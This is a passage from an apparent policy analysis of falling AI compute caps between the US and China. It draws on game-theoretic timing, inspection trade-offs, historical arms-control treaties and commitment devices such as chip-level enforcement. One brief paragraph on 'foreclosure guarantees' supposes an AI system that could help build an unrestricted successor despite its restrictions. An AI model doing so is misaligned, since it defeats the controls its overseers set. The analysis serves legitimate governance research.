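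This complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument that shared fear can hold an agreement together, because a government that is terrified of a race may be too afraid to punish a cheater by joining one. However, fear of catastrophe also helps deter cheating. With Gan's other values and a 2.3% risk from cooperating, complying would still be worth more than a breakout that was sure to go unanswered if the breakout carried more than about a 29% risk of catastrophe. The agreement is in most danger when a government thinks that advancing alone is fairly safe but a race is not.

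Governments may also hesitate for ordinary political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government usually avoids confronting violations to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That claim is sweeping, but in Gan's example even one month's hesitation shortens the agreement by about four months.

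### How far to trust the dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author preprint, and Gan chose its payoffs rather than estimating them. He says he had no evidence to guide the values he put on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is just as arbitrary. The lag of about six months and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it himself.

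The results depend heavily on how much each country is assumed to value strategic control. If that value were 8 instead of 4, a breakout would be more tempting, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months and cooperation would end around month 11. Some other inputs, such as the pace of development, hardly matter. When Gan assumed that full-speed development from automated engineering to AI that outperforms every human scientist takes 36 months instead of 18, the last month of cooperation moved only from 18.9 to 19.1.

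Being overtaken may not harm the leader much. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader. But if the leader waits out the whole 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to learn from and less research capacity of its own. Cheating therefore gives the follower a decisive gain only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before the leader recovers. If only finishing first matters, the time to respond loses most of its importance.

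The game also leaves out repeated renewal, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. It assumes that a country can't call off a breakout. The general claim that growing compute shortens the window holds despite most of these doubts, but the specific month in which an agreement would fail is only an illustration.

### If chips are cut while algorithms improve

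Gan models a pause, so applying his timeline to a falling compute cap requires some inference. In his baseline, hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve as long as both sides comply. Under a cap on compute alone, legal research would keep improving algorithms. A rough way to include this is to treat better algorithms as extra chips. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves fourfold a year, near the low end of the estimates.

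- If the cap limits only the size of training runs and both states keep adding chips at the old pace, the effective compute available to a cheater grows 16-fold a year. That is the same as hardware doubling every three months, for which Gan's last month is 10.9.
- If the number of chips is frozen, effective compute grows fourfold, as in his baseline, and cooperation lasts until month 18.9.
- If both states also give up three-quarters of their chips each year, effective compute stays level and the window stays at 12 months.

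So a cap that removes hardware could keep the time to respond from shrinking, while a limit on training runs alone could make it shrink faster than it would in a simple pause.

Real cuts would come in steps. With frozen chips and annual cuts, the window would shrink from 12 months to 8.6 just before each cut and then return to 12, never reaching the critical 6.89 months. With a cut every two years, it would reach that point about five months before the first cut was due. If efficiency improved by 16x a year, the median trend in MIRI's analysis, even annual cuts would come about a month too late. The window is shortest just before a cut, which is also when a state has most to lose by complying. A state that doubts whether the next cut will happen must expect the window to keep shrinking.

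Secret improvements in algorithms could eliminate the wait. If the follower finds a method four times as efficient and keeps it secret, its catch-up time on the first day of the pause is 8.6 months instead of 12. If the method is 16 times as efficient, the catch-up time is 5.7 months, and the agreement is already past its limit without the leader knowing.

Hidden chips also matter more as the legal stock shrinks. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on finding them. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would matter little while the legal stock is large, but after three annual fourfold cuts, the legal stock would also be about 1.5% of the original. If one state owned all the hidden chips, it would then have about as much compute in secret as both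 states together had in the open.

Cutting hardware also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a state that has scrapped its chips can't quickly restart. In Gan's example, the window is the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. The catch-up time is 12 months on the first day and the critical window is 6.89 months, so a state that needs more than about five months to rebuild can't support the agreement even at the start. Storing the chips would solve that problem, but a cheater could take its own chips out of storage just as quickly.

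The analogy between algorithms and chips is loose. Better methods might spread to both states and help the victim recover, or they might help a small secret project much more than extra chips would. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller clusters as efficiency rose, so the cost of monitoring, which Gan holds fixed, would probably increase. If that cost were twice the baseline, his agreement would never start.

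### Why states refuse inspectors

Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring and says that he leaves out the risk to security. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the budget for inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming, and argue instead that states refuse inspections because inspectors see too much.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. A deal must allow enough monitoring that secret arming would probably fail, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors need a 40% chance of detecting a breach to deter one. If the access that gives them a 60% chance is still safe, any level between 40% and 60% will work. If access becomes dangerous at 30%, any monitoring good enough to deter a breach would also be dangerous.

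Without the second requirement, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however fast a state could arm and however slowly its rival could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would end up where it would have been without one, so both might as well save the cost of arming. This result is far more hopeful than Gan's, but it depends on inspection being harmless and nearly free. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57% of the gain from cooperation on the first day. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

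Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. To prove it had no weapons, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Debs and Monteiro doubt that any inspectors could have proved there were none, but Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion, at modest cost.

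Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. During the Cold War, the first talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. The Americans eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. A treaty became possible when negotiators settled for closer checks at fewer places, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

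The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The same trade-off appears in very different settings and explains which weapons the powers managed to limit, although the rivalries' share of spending doesn't prove that it blocked most of the possible agreements in them.

For AI, the trade-off looks mild for some checks and severe for others. Large data centres are few, easy to spot and mostly commercial, so counting them reveals little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and visits to suspect sites as ways to find undeclared ones, though it expects that a well-guarded site underwater or otherwise hidden would be hard to find this way. Checking what the chips are computing is riskier because, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025)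 warns, inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weaknesses, which would make later sabotage easier. Proving how much compute a training run used would probably reveal little about how to build better AI, so it is the nearest equivalent to the missile sensor.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors come across fewer secrets. This is easier for new data centres than for existing ones, and it gets harder as armed forces come to rely on AI themselves. Because China's political system is more closed, intrusive inspections would probably also be harder for Beijing to accept than for Washington, just as the Soviet Union resisted them more than the United States did.

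The trade-off would tighten over time as Gan's window shortens. Inspectors would have to find a breach sooner, which generally takes more visits and wider access, but the amount of access a government considers safe might not change. In his example, each unit of monitoring costs 27 to carry out. If it also exposed secrets worth slightly more than 20 to each government, the agreement would fail on the first day, with the whole 12-month window still open.

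## What past promises of later reductions show

Governments have several times promised to give up something valuable years in the future. Such promises are rare in arms control, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, but a few ran long enough for outsiders to see whether the parties kept them. Statistical studies of war offer another check, because if Fearon and Powell are right, states should fight more often when one expects the other to grow much stronger.

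### Do expected shifts in power lead to war?

Researchers can measure how much stronger a state became, but not what its rival's leaders expected at the time, so some use later events as a substitute for those expectations. *Commitment Problems*, an online teaching text, tests whether pairs of states are more likely to have a military dispute in a given year if their relative power is about to change. This method assumes that leaders foresaw these changes perfectly. It also relies on the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. By 2007 that index put China well ahead of the United States, so it is a poor guide to who leads in AI.

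Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to reconstruct the expectations instead. They built a statistical model to forecast power, used it to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war, then looked at who started wars against whom. As a state's expected chance of winning rose, other states became more likely to attack it. That supports the theory, but war is so rare that even a strong effect leaves the yearly danger low. If two states normally had an invented 1 in 10,000 chance of going to war each year, an expected shift that tripled the risk would raise it to 3 in 10,000.

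In an earlier test, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) found instead that the motive was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings can be true because the motive may be just as common among states that don't fight.

The size of the shifts may partly explain why the two studies disagree. In Powell's model, a shift matters only if it exceeds what the two sides save by avoiding conflict. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that states that see a rival's rise coming grant its demands bit by bit, so grievances never build up. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". So a study that averages over thousands of small shifts could find almost nothing even if the theory is right about the large ones. In the model from *Preventive war and sovereign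 debt* (2022), the most dangerous shifts are unlikely but extreme, which is how many people picture a breakthrough in AI. The article extends Lemke's data on major powers from 1816 to 1992, but its evidence concerns a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

Nuclear programmes offer a cleaner test because rivals know roughly what a bomb would change. *Unfair Fights* (Schub, 2017) used them to study which expected shifts in power are dangerous. The risk was greatest when a dominant power faced a weak but rising state, and much lower when the rising state was about to draw level. The United States and China look more like the second case.

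Preventive wars are hard to count as well as to predict. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, and its best estimate is that 29% of them, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. But Levy points out in *Preventive War* that most wars have several causes, so the label depends on how much weight the historian gives to each. The count also leaves out shifts in power that did not lead to war.

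Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides how far power will shift. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), one player made offers to another in two rounds, and the first player's odds of winning a fight rose between rounds. The second player fought less often when this shift was smaller, when the first player could bind itself in advance, and when the players could talk or met repeatedly. These results fit the theory, though the stakes were tiny compared with those that governments face.

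None of these studies measures how often states abandon an agreement. A state loses far less by leaving a compute cap than by starting a war, so even a shift in power too small to cause a war could cause a withdrawal.

### START I: scheduled cuts through a collapse

The *START I Treaty*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, comes closest to a falling cap on something of military value. It set three deadlines for cutting long-range nuclear weapons, counted from the day it took effect. The starting totals come from data the two sides exchanged for the treaty.

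| Date | Missiles and heavy bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990, United States | 2,246 | 10,563 |
| September 1990, Soviet Union | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| Limit after 36 months | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Limit after 60 months | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Limit after 84 months | 1,600 | 6,000 |

The cuts grew steeper towards the end. The warhead limit fell by 600 a year in the second phase and by 975 a year in the third. The Soviet Union also promised to eliminate 22 launchers for its heaviest missile, the SS-18, every year for seven years, according to *START* (1991), the Federation of American Scientists' online summary of the treaty.

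Less than five months after the signing, the Soviet Union ceased to exist, leaving strategic weapons in four new states. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took its place in the treaty, and the last three agreed to eliminate all their weapons covered by START within seven years. NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, says that working out this succession contributed to a three-year delay in bringing the treaty into force. It took effect on 5 December 1994, so the last deadline fell on 5 December 2001. By then the United States had 5,949 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and Russia had 5,518. In the preamble to New START (the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), the two governments confirmed that they had reached the START levels.

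Russia's economy shrank by about 40% during the 1990s, a larger shift in power than in most forecasts of an AI race over so short a time. Yet Russia stayed in the treaty. The treaty had not caused its decline, so leaving would not have stopped it, and staying limited an opponent that could far better afford new missiles. The United States was also paying for much of the dismantling. If a compute cap itself caused a state's decline, however, that state could stop the decline by leaving.

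The United States was only slightly better placed to gain by breaking the treaty. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred more would not have let either escape retaliation. War between them would also have been so destructive that the surplus from peace, in Powell's terms, was very large.

Russia would probably have retired many of its missiles anyway, since they were ageing and it could not replace them all. The agreed limit seems to have had more influence on how far the United States cut. It finished within 1% of the warhead limit, and from 1997 Congress barred the Pentagon from going below START I levels until the next treaty took effect.

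The treaty also made cheating hard to hide, partly through rules that counted what inspectors could see. Each deployed launcher counted as holding a missile, even if it was empty. Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and a new type generally counted as carrying the most warheads it had released in a test. A new silo counted once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or a year after digging began, whichever came first. A similar rule for compute would treat a data centre as full of the best available chips once it had a roof and a power supply.

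The next schedule of reductions between the same two countries, START II, never took effect. Signed in January 1993, it would have limited each side to 3,800–4,250 warheads in a first phase and 3,000–3,500 in a second. Russia withdrew on 14 June 2002 because, according to NTI, the United States had not completed ratification and had just left the treaty that limited missile defences. Better defences would have made each remaining Russian missile less useful. An agreement on chips could fail in the same way if one side gained an advantage in something the agreement did not cover, such as algorithms.

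### The Montreal Protocol: cuts that came early

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. For industrialised countries, the original text froze the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The parties tightened this schedule twice before the first cut was due. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production and consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

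The United States, the largest producer, had little reason to break the promise. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Cass Sunstein, 2007) reproduces Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the original protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over several generations. Even if the United States had cut alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. In the earlier formula for reputation, *c*, the saving from skipping a cut, was negative, so even a government that cared nothing for its reputation had reason to comply.

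The expectation of later cuts also changed what companies did beforehand. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed in 1986 as an agreement came closer, and producers were selling new refrigerants within a few years of the signing. These substitutes made an early end to CFCs cheaper, so governments could agree to it. The flood plain is the opposite case, because people build there expecting the government to change its mind.

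The voting rule also helped, because the 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China can stop a lower cap from lasting. The Montreal negotiators could accept the stricter rule partly because no country feared that losing the vote would threaten its survival.

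Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and it stopped only in 2000, after foreign donors had agreed to help pay for closing the plants. A more worrying breach emerged in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of several years before anyone noticed and responded, but in Gan's example a cheater needs less than a year to overtake its rival.

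### Article VI: a promise without a date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It does not specify how many weapons to eliminate or set a deadline for disarmament.

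The nuclear powers gained from delay because they kept their weapons while most other countries went without, much as A benefits first in the announced-cut example. The world's stockpile rose from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell to about 12,000 by 2025, mainly because the Cold War ended. The United States went from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in September 2023, according to its declassified figures. China is also bound by Article VI, but its stockpile has grown. The Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024.

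Breaches of this promise are hard to identify because a government can always claim it is willing to talk. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later sued three nuclear-armed states over disarmament, but the court dismissed the cases in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction.

Article VI still had some influence. The United States and the Soviet Union cited it in the preamble to START I, though governments find it easy to cite old commitments when they already want a deal. A promise with a deadline did better, but the deadline was for finishing talks, which is much easier to meet than one for giving something up. When NPT members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they also agreed to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by the end of 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, and the ban opened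 for signature in September 1996. It has never taken effect, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so.

The non-nuclear members could have responded to the delay by leaving the treaty, which requires three months' notice. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most of the others benefit from their neighbours' restraint whatever the nuclear powers do, so their threat to leave is weak. A promise to cut compute could become hard to enforce for the same reason if countries without large AI projects accepted limits first and had no good way to withdraw.

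### The Budapest Memorandum: assurances after disarmament

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. NTI describes intense debate within Ukraine over what to do with them. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to hand the warheads to Russia for dismantling in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American aid. The two countries were to take matching first steps within ten months, with Ukraine sending at least 200 warheads and Russia sending fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Each country could see what the other had delivered before it went further. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

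In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend it, and Russia has a veto in the Security Council. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, less than twenty years after the last warhead had left Ukraine, and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has claimed that the memorandum only ruled out using nuclear weapons, but the text contradicts this.

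Ukraine could not take back what it had given up, so Russia lost nothing under the earlier deal by breaking its promise. By 2014, only the likely reaction of Ukraine and other countries could restrain Russia, and Russia evidently judged that reaction bearable. Inspections would not have helped, because everyone could already see the Russian troops.

Shifting power may explain the timing of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that the invasion fits the logic of preventive war, with Russia as the declining state. Others put more weight on Vladimir Putin's view that Ukraine is not a real nation. Levy's warning about wars with several causes applies here. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much each motive counted.

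It is also unclear whether Ukraine would have been safer if it had refused. It did not control the launch codes, keeping the weapons would have been expensive, and Russia and the West might have isolated it or taken harsher action. But the case suggests that scheduled cuts are risky for a side that gives up its advantage first and then relies on the other side's assurances for decades.

### How close these cases come to a compute cap

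| Promise | Military value | Ease of inspection | Substitutes | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | High overall, low for the surplus warheads | Good for silos, submarines and bombers | The thousands of weapons each side kept | Slow |
| Montreal Protocol | Very low | Good for factories, slow for secret production | Available and soon cheaper | Fast, which made cuts easier |
| NPT Article VI | Very high as stocks approach zero | Hard for a few hidden warheads | None the nuclear powers accept | Slow |
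| Budapest Memorandum | Very high for Ukraine | Easy, both for warheads and for an invasion | Fuel, aid and assurances | Slow |
| Falling compute cap | Possibly very high | Good for large data centres, poor for algorithms | Better use of permitted chips | Fast, which makes breaches more powerful |

The largest difference is technical change. A chip that escapes inspection can do more each year as AI methods improve, whereas a warhead missed by inspectors in 1994 was no more destructive in 2001.

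Better training methods also help a state that complies, much as the new refrigerants did. But unlike the refrigerants, which removed the reason to make CFCs, better training methods give a state more reason to want chips.

The level of a cap also matters. START I left both countries with enough weapons to deter an attack, so the last thousand they gave up mattered little. The first cuts to compute might also matter little. Deeper cuts would start to resemble complete nuclear disarmament, for which the nuclear powers have never been willing to set a date and after which a small hidden stock of weapons could be decisive.

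### What four cases can and cannot establish

Four hand-picked cases can't establish how often states keep promises of later cuts. These cases are famous partly because of how they ended, and adding START II would change the tally. Even if they had been drawn at random, counting START I and Montreal as kept and the other two as broken would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the share of promises kept.

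The promises that states make are also a biased sample. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most of the treaties they sign require little more than they would have done anyway. START I and Montreal both partly fit that description. A falling compute cap that required a great deal of states would go beyond what these successful treaties required.

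The cases count against the strong claim that promised cuts make no difference. Chemical companies were investing in substitutes years before governments had to reduce CFCs, so an announced cut can have an effect before it falls due. The United States also made a late cut to its military power without an enforcer in 2001, a decade after signing, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Sceptics can reply that neither cut required much sacrifice by the time it came, but promises may still work when the temptation to break them is small.

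The order in which the parties delivered also seems to have mattered. Under START I, the two countries made their cuts over the same years, and each could have stopped if the other did. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel worked in a similar way, but Ukraine also depended on promises that other states were to keep after it had given up its weapons. The non-nuclear members of the NPT were in the same position after giving up their right to build such weapons. In both cases, the states that made the promises already had what they wanted.

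## Ways to make a later cut hard to cancel

Under the MIRI draft, either government can stop a lower cap from lasting just by withholding its approval, without breaking any rule or leaving the agreement. Other designs would make this harder by taking the decision away from the government or by attaching worse consequences to going back on the cut.

### Cuts that take effect by default

The simplest change is to reverse the voting rule, so that each cut takes effect on its scheduled date unless both governments agree to stop it. In the announced-cut example, A gains 2 by skipping the cut, while B loses if it has held back in the meantime. If the cut needs both governments' approval, A refuses and the old cap stays. Under the reversed rule, B won't agree to stop the cut, so A must either make it or openly break the agreement.

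The reversed rule only indirectly weakens the premise that nobody can make a state carry out a cut. A still has its chips and can go on using them, but it can no longer skip the cut without breaking the agreement. This changes A's decision only if breaking the agreement lowers its payoff by more than 2. The rule also improves B's bargaining position, because A has to offer B something in return for a delay.

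The Iran nuclear deal contained a rule of this kind, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites as a partly automatic punishment. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council couldn't block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. But Russia and China declared the move invalid, and the rule couldn't make them apply the sanctions. A compute cap would be harder still to enforce, because the great powers would have to make the cuts themselves.

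### When the timetable is wrong

Negotiators would have to choose the size of an automatic cut years ahead. Suppose they choose the opening schedule's threefold yearly cuts, which lower the cap from 10^25 to 3.7×10^23 FLOP in three years. The table shows how far the lowered cap would be from the one that would have held AI capability steady.

| Actual efficiency gain per year | Cap needed after 3 years | The agreed cap is |
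|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.25×10^24 | 3.4 times too low |
| 3x | 3.7×10^23 | about right |
| 10x | 10^22 | 37 times too high |
| 16x | 2.4×10^21 | 152 times too high |

A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because both states may want to raise a low cap, but whichever state has the better algorithms can refuse to lower a high one. This is a reason to agree on steep cuts and relax them later by joint consent. But steep cuts also increase the temptation to leave the agreement, and the state that suffers less from a tight cap can demand concessions for relaxing it.

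Negotiators could instead tie each cut to measured progress. They would then have to agree on a measure, which is hard when published estimates differ widely. Developers would also have a new reason to keep better methods secret, since publishing them would lead to deeper cuts.

### Giving the decision to an independent body

Central banks face a similar choice between rules and flexibility. A surprise burst of inflation raises employment for a while, so governments are tempted to create one. Workers expect this and demand higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that society does better if it hands monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This dislike should have limits, because a banker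 who cared only about inflation would do nothing for employment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

A simplified calculation shows how the same trade-off might work for a compute cap. Suppose a government that decides on the day always sets the cap too high by *b*, measured in powers of ten. A timetable fixed at signing is right on average, but its typical error is σ, because nobody can predict algorithmic progress. Let the harm grow with the square of the error. The government's choice then costs *b*² and the timetable costs σ² on average. A body that gives weight *w* to the timetable and 1 − *w* to the government's wishes costs

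(1 − *w*)²*b*² + *w*²σ²

which is smallest when *w* = *b*²/(*b*² + σ²). This is always between 0 and 1, so some mixture does better than either a rigid timetable or a free choice.

Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year implies a σ of about 0.55 for a cut one year ahead. If the government would set the cap ten times too high, *b* is 1. The loss is then 1.0 if the government chooses freely, 0.30 under the timetable, and 0.23 under the best mixture, which puts about three-quarters of the weight on the timetable. But if the government would set the cap only twice too high, the loss from free choice is 0.09, so a rigid timetable would do more than three times as much harm as letting the government break its promise.

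For AI, the independent body might be a group of specialists with a mandate to hold capability steady. They could respond to a new training method without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to agree, and neither government could cancel a cut by itself.

Unlike a central bank, which sets its interest rate directly, the specialists could only publish a number and hope that two governments obeyed it. Courts, voters and investors help restrain a government that attacks its own central bank, but they would do much less to restrain one that ignored an international body, especially if it claimed that national security was at stake. Appointments would also be a problem. Rogoff's argument implies choosing directors who worry about AI more than the governments do, but each government would prefer directors who worried mainly about the other side's AI.

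### Four kinds of cost

A government that won't delegate the decision to cut compute can still make that decision harder to reverse. Patell and Guest, who work at the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine ways to do this for a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. If rivals believed this, they would have less reason to attack before America gained the lead. The paper is about restraint after a country has pulled ahead, so applying it to promised compute cuts extends its argument.

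They distinguish four kinds of cost, following the political scientist Kai Quek. The last column of the table applies each to a compute cap.

| Cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise matter? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise | Leaders stake their reputation on a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building offices for the inspectors |
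| Installment | Later | No | Paying the inspectors' salaries every year |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

The model has two states, A and B. A is about to gain a decisive lead, and it may be restrained or aggressive, but B can't tell which. A first makes some sacrifice to show its good intentions. B then either attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains its lead and decides whether to use it against B.

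Suppose a war would leave each side 3 worse off, and an aggressive A would gain 10 by using its lead. To avoid the war, A would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 if it is restrained, but up to 13 if it is aggressive, because avoiding the war also lets it collect the 10 later. An aggressive A will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

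Tying hands can work because A's loss depends on what A does. If A loses 11 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive A would end up 1 worse off by using its lead, so B doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. Reducible costs work the same way. In both cases, the loss must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

A government under a compute cap therefore can't prove it will make the third cut just by spending a lot on the agreement at the start. A government that planned to leave before the cut would spend just as much if doing so kept its rival from building in the meantime. The spending helps only if it makes leaving more damaging to the government or the cut less damaging.

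Compute cuts are also harder to promise, in one respect, than restraint is in the model. Every state gives up something when it lowers its cap, so even a peaceful government has a reason to skip the cut. A restrained state in the model loses nothing by keeping its word, because it never wanted to use its lead.

### Stronger states and new governments

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be small to a much stronger state. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a deposit of hundreds of billions of dollars might no longer matter. A dominant country might also stop caring what others thought of it. Its voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they gained from it. The paper suggests increasing the deposit as the economy grows,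 or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

A penalty of 3 is enough to deter A while skipping the cut saves it only 2, but it is too small if skipping would later save 12. A cap that works should reduce this problem, since it keeps either state from gaining the kind of lead that would make skipping so attractive. A secret lead in algorithms would make the problem worse, because the rival wouldn't know that the penalty had become too small.

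The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that governments and their aims change. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose B loses 3 if it fights and 30 if it waits and the promise is broken. B should then wait only if it thinks the chance of a later government breaking the promise despite the penalty is at most 10%. If each new government has a 6% chance of doing so, B can tolerate one change of government but not two, since two would raise the combined chance to about 12%.

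A penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive government from cancelling the cut would still work if an election brought one to power. But shifting power makes such a penalty hard to guarantee, so the problems of changing governments and shifting power make each other worse.

Some of the paper's nearer-term suggestions would slow a new government down. They include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over military first strikes. An equivalent for compute would be a law requiring a vote in Congress before the president could raise the cap. China has no independent legislature to impose such a check, so Beijing would have to offer something else in return.

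Patell and Guest think that restraint is very hard to make credible if a rival is sure that America will gain a decisive lead and use it. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure, because partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. Partial reassurance could also help a compute agreement. In the three-year example, D stayed if it thought the chance that R would make its cut was above 20%. If a measure raised this chance from 10% to 25%, R would still probably break its promise in the third year, but the agreement would not collapse in the first.

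### Removing the option

The paper describes a "foreclosure guarantee," which would make the forbidden action difficult or impossible instead of merely expensive. For example, a country might build only AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that always refused to. If this worked, the guarantee would hold even if the country's economy grew stronger or a new president took office.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would work. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others. An AI with no training in weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

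Patell and Guest also consider a device that would punish a breach automatically, such as a switch that cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Nobody would then have to decide to impose the punishment. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and an override to guard against one would also let the government escape the punishment. The government could also build new data centres without the switch.

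*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about bargaining between AI systems, argues that others may find it easier to trust a simple commitment device than the complicated mind that set it up, because they can see how the device works. The standard example is a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. An arms-control device is rarely so simple, and the rival also has to be sure that the other side has no hidden way to get around it.

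### Limits built into the chips

The most developed proposal for removing the option to cancel would have the chips enforce the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. The second processor can prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed under a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the details. It can also block computations that break an agreed set of rules. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

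Onni Aarne and James Petrie compare two uses of these devices in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Under a verification-only agreement, the devices report what the chips are doing but don't restrict them, so if one state breaks the agreement, both can immediately turn all their chips to the forbidden work. They worry that the result would be a sudden and very dangerous race.

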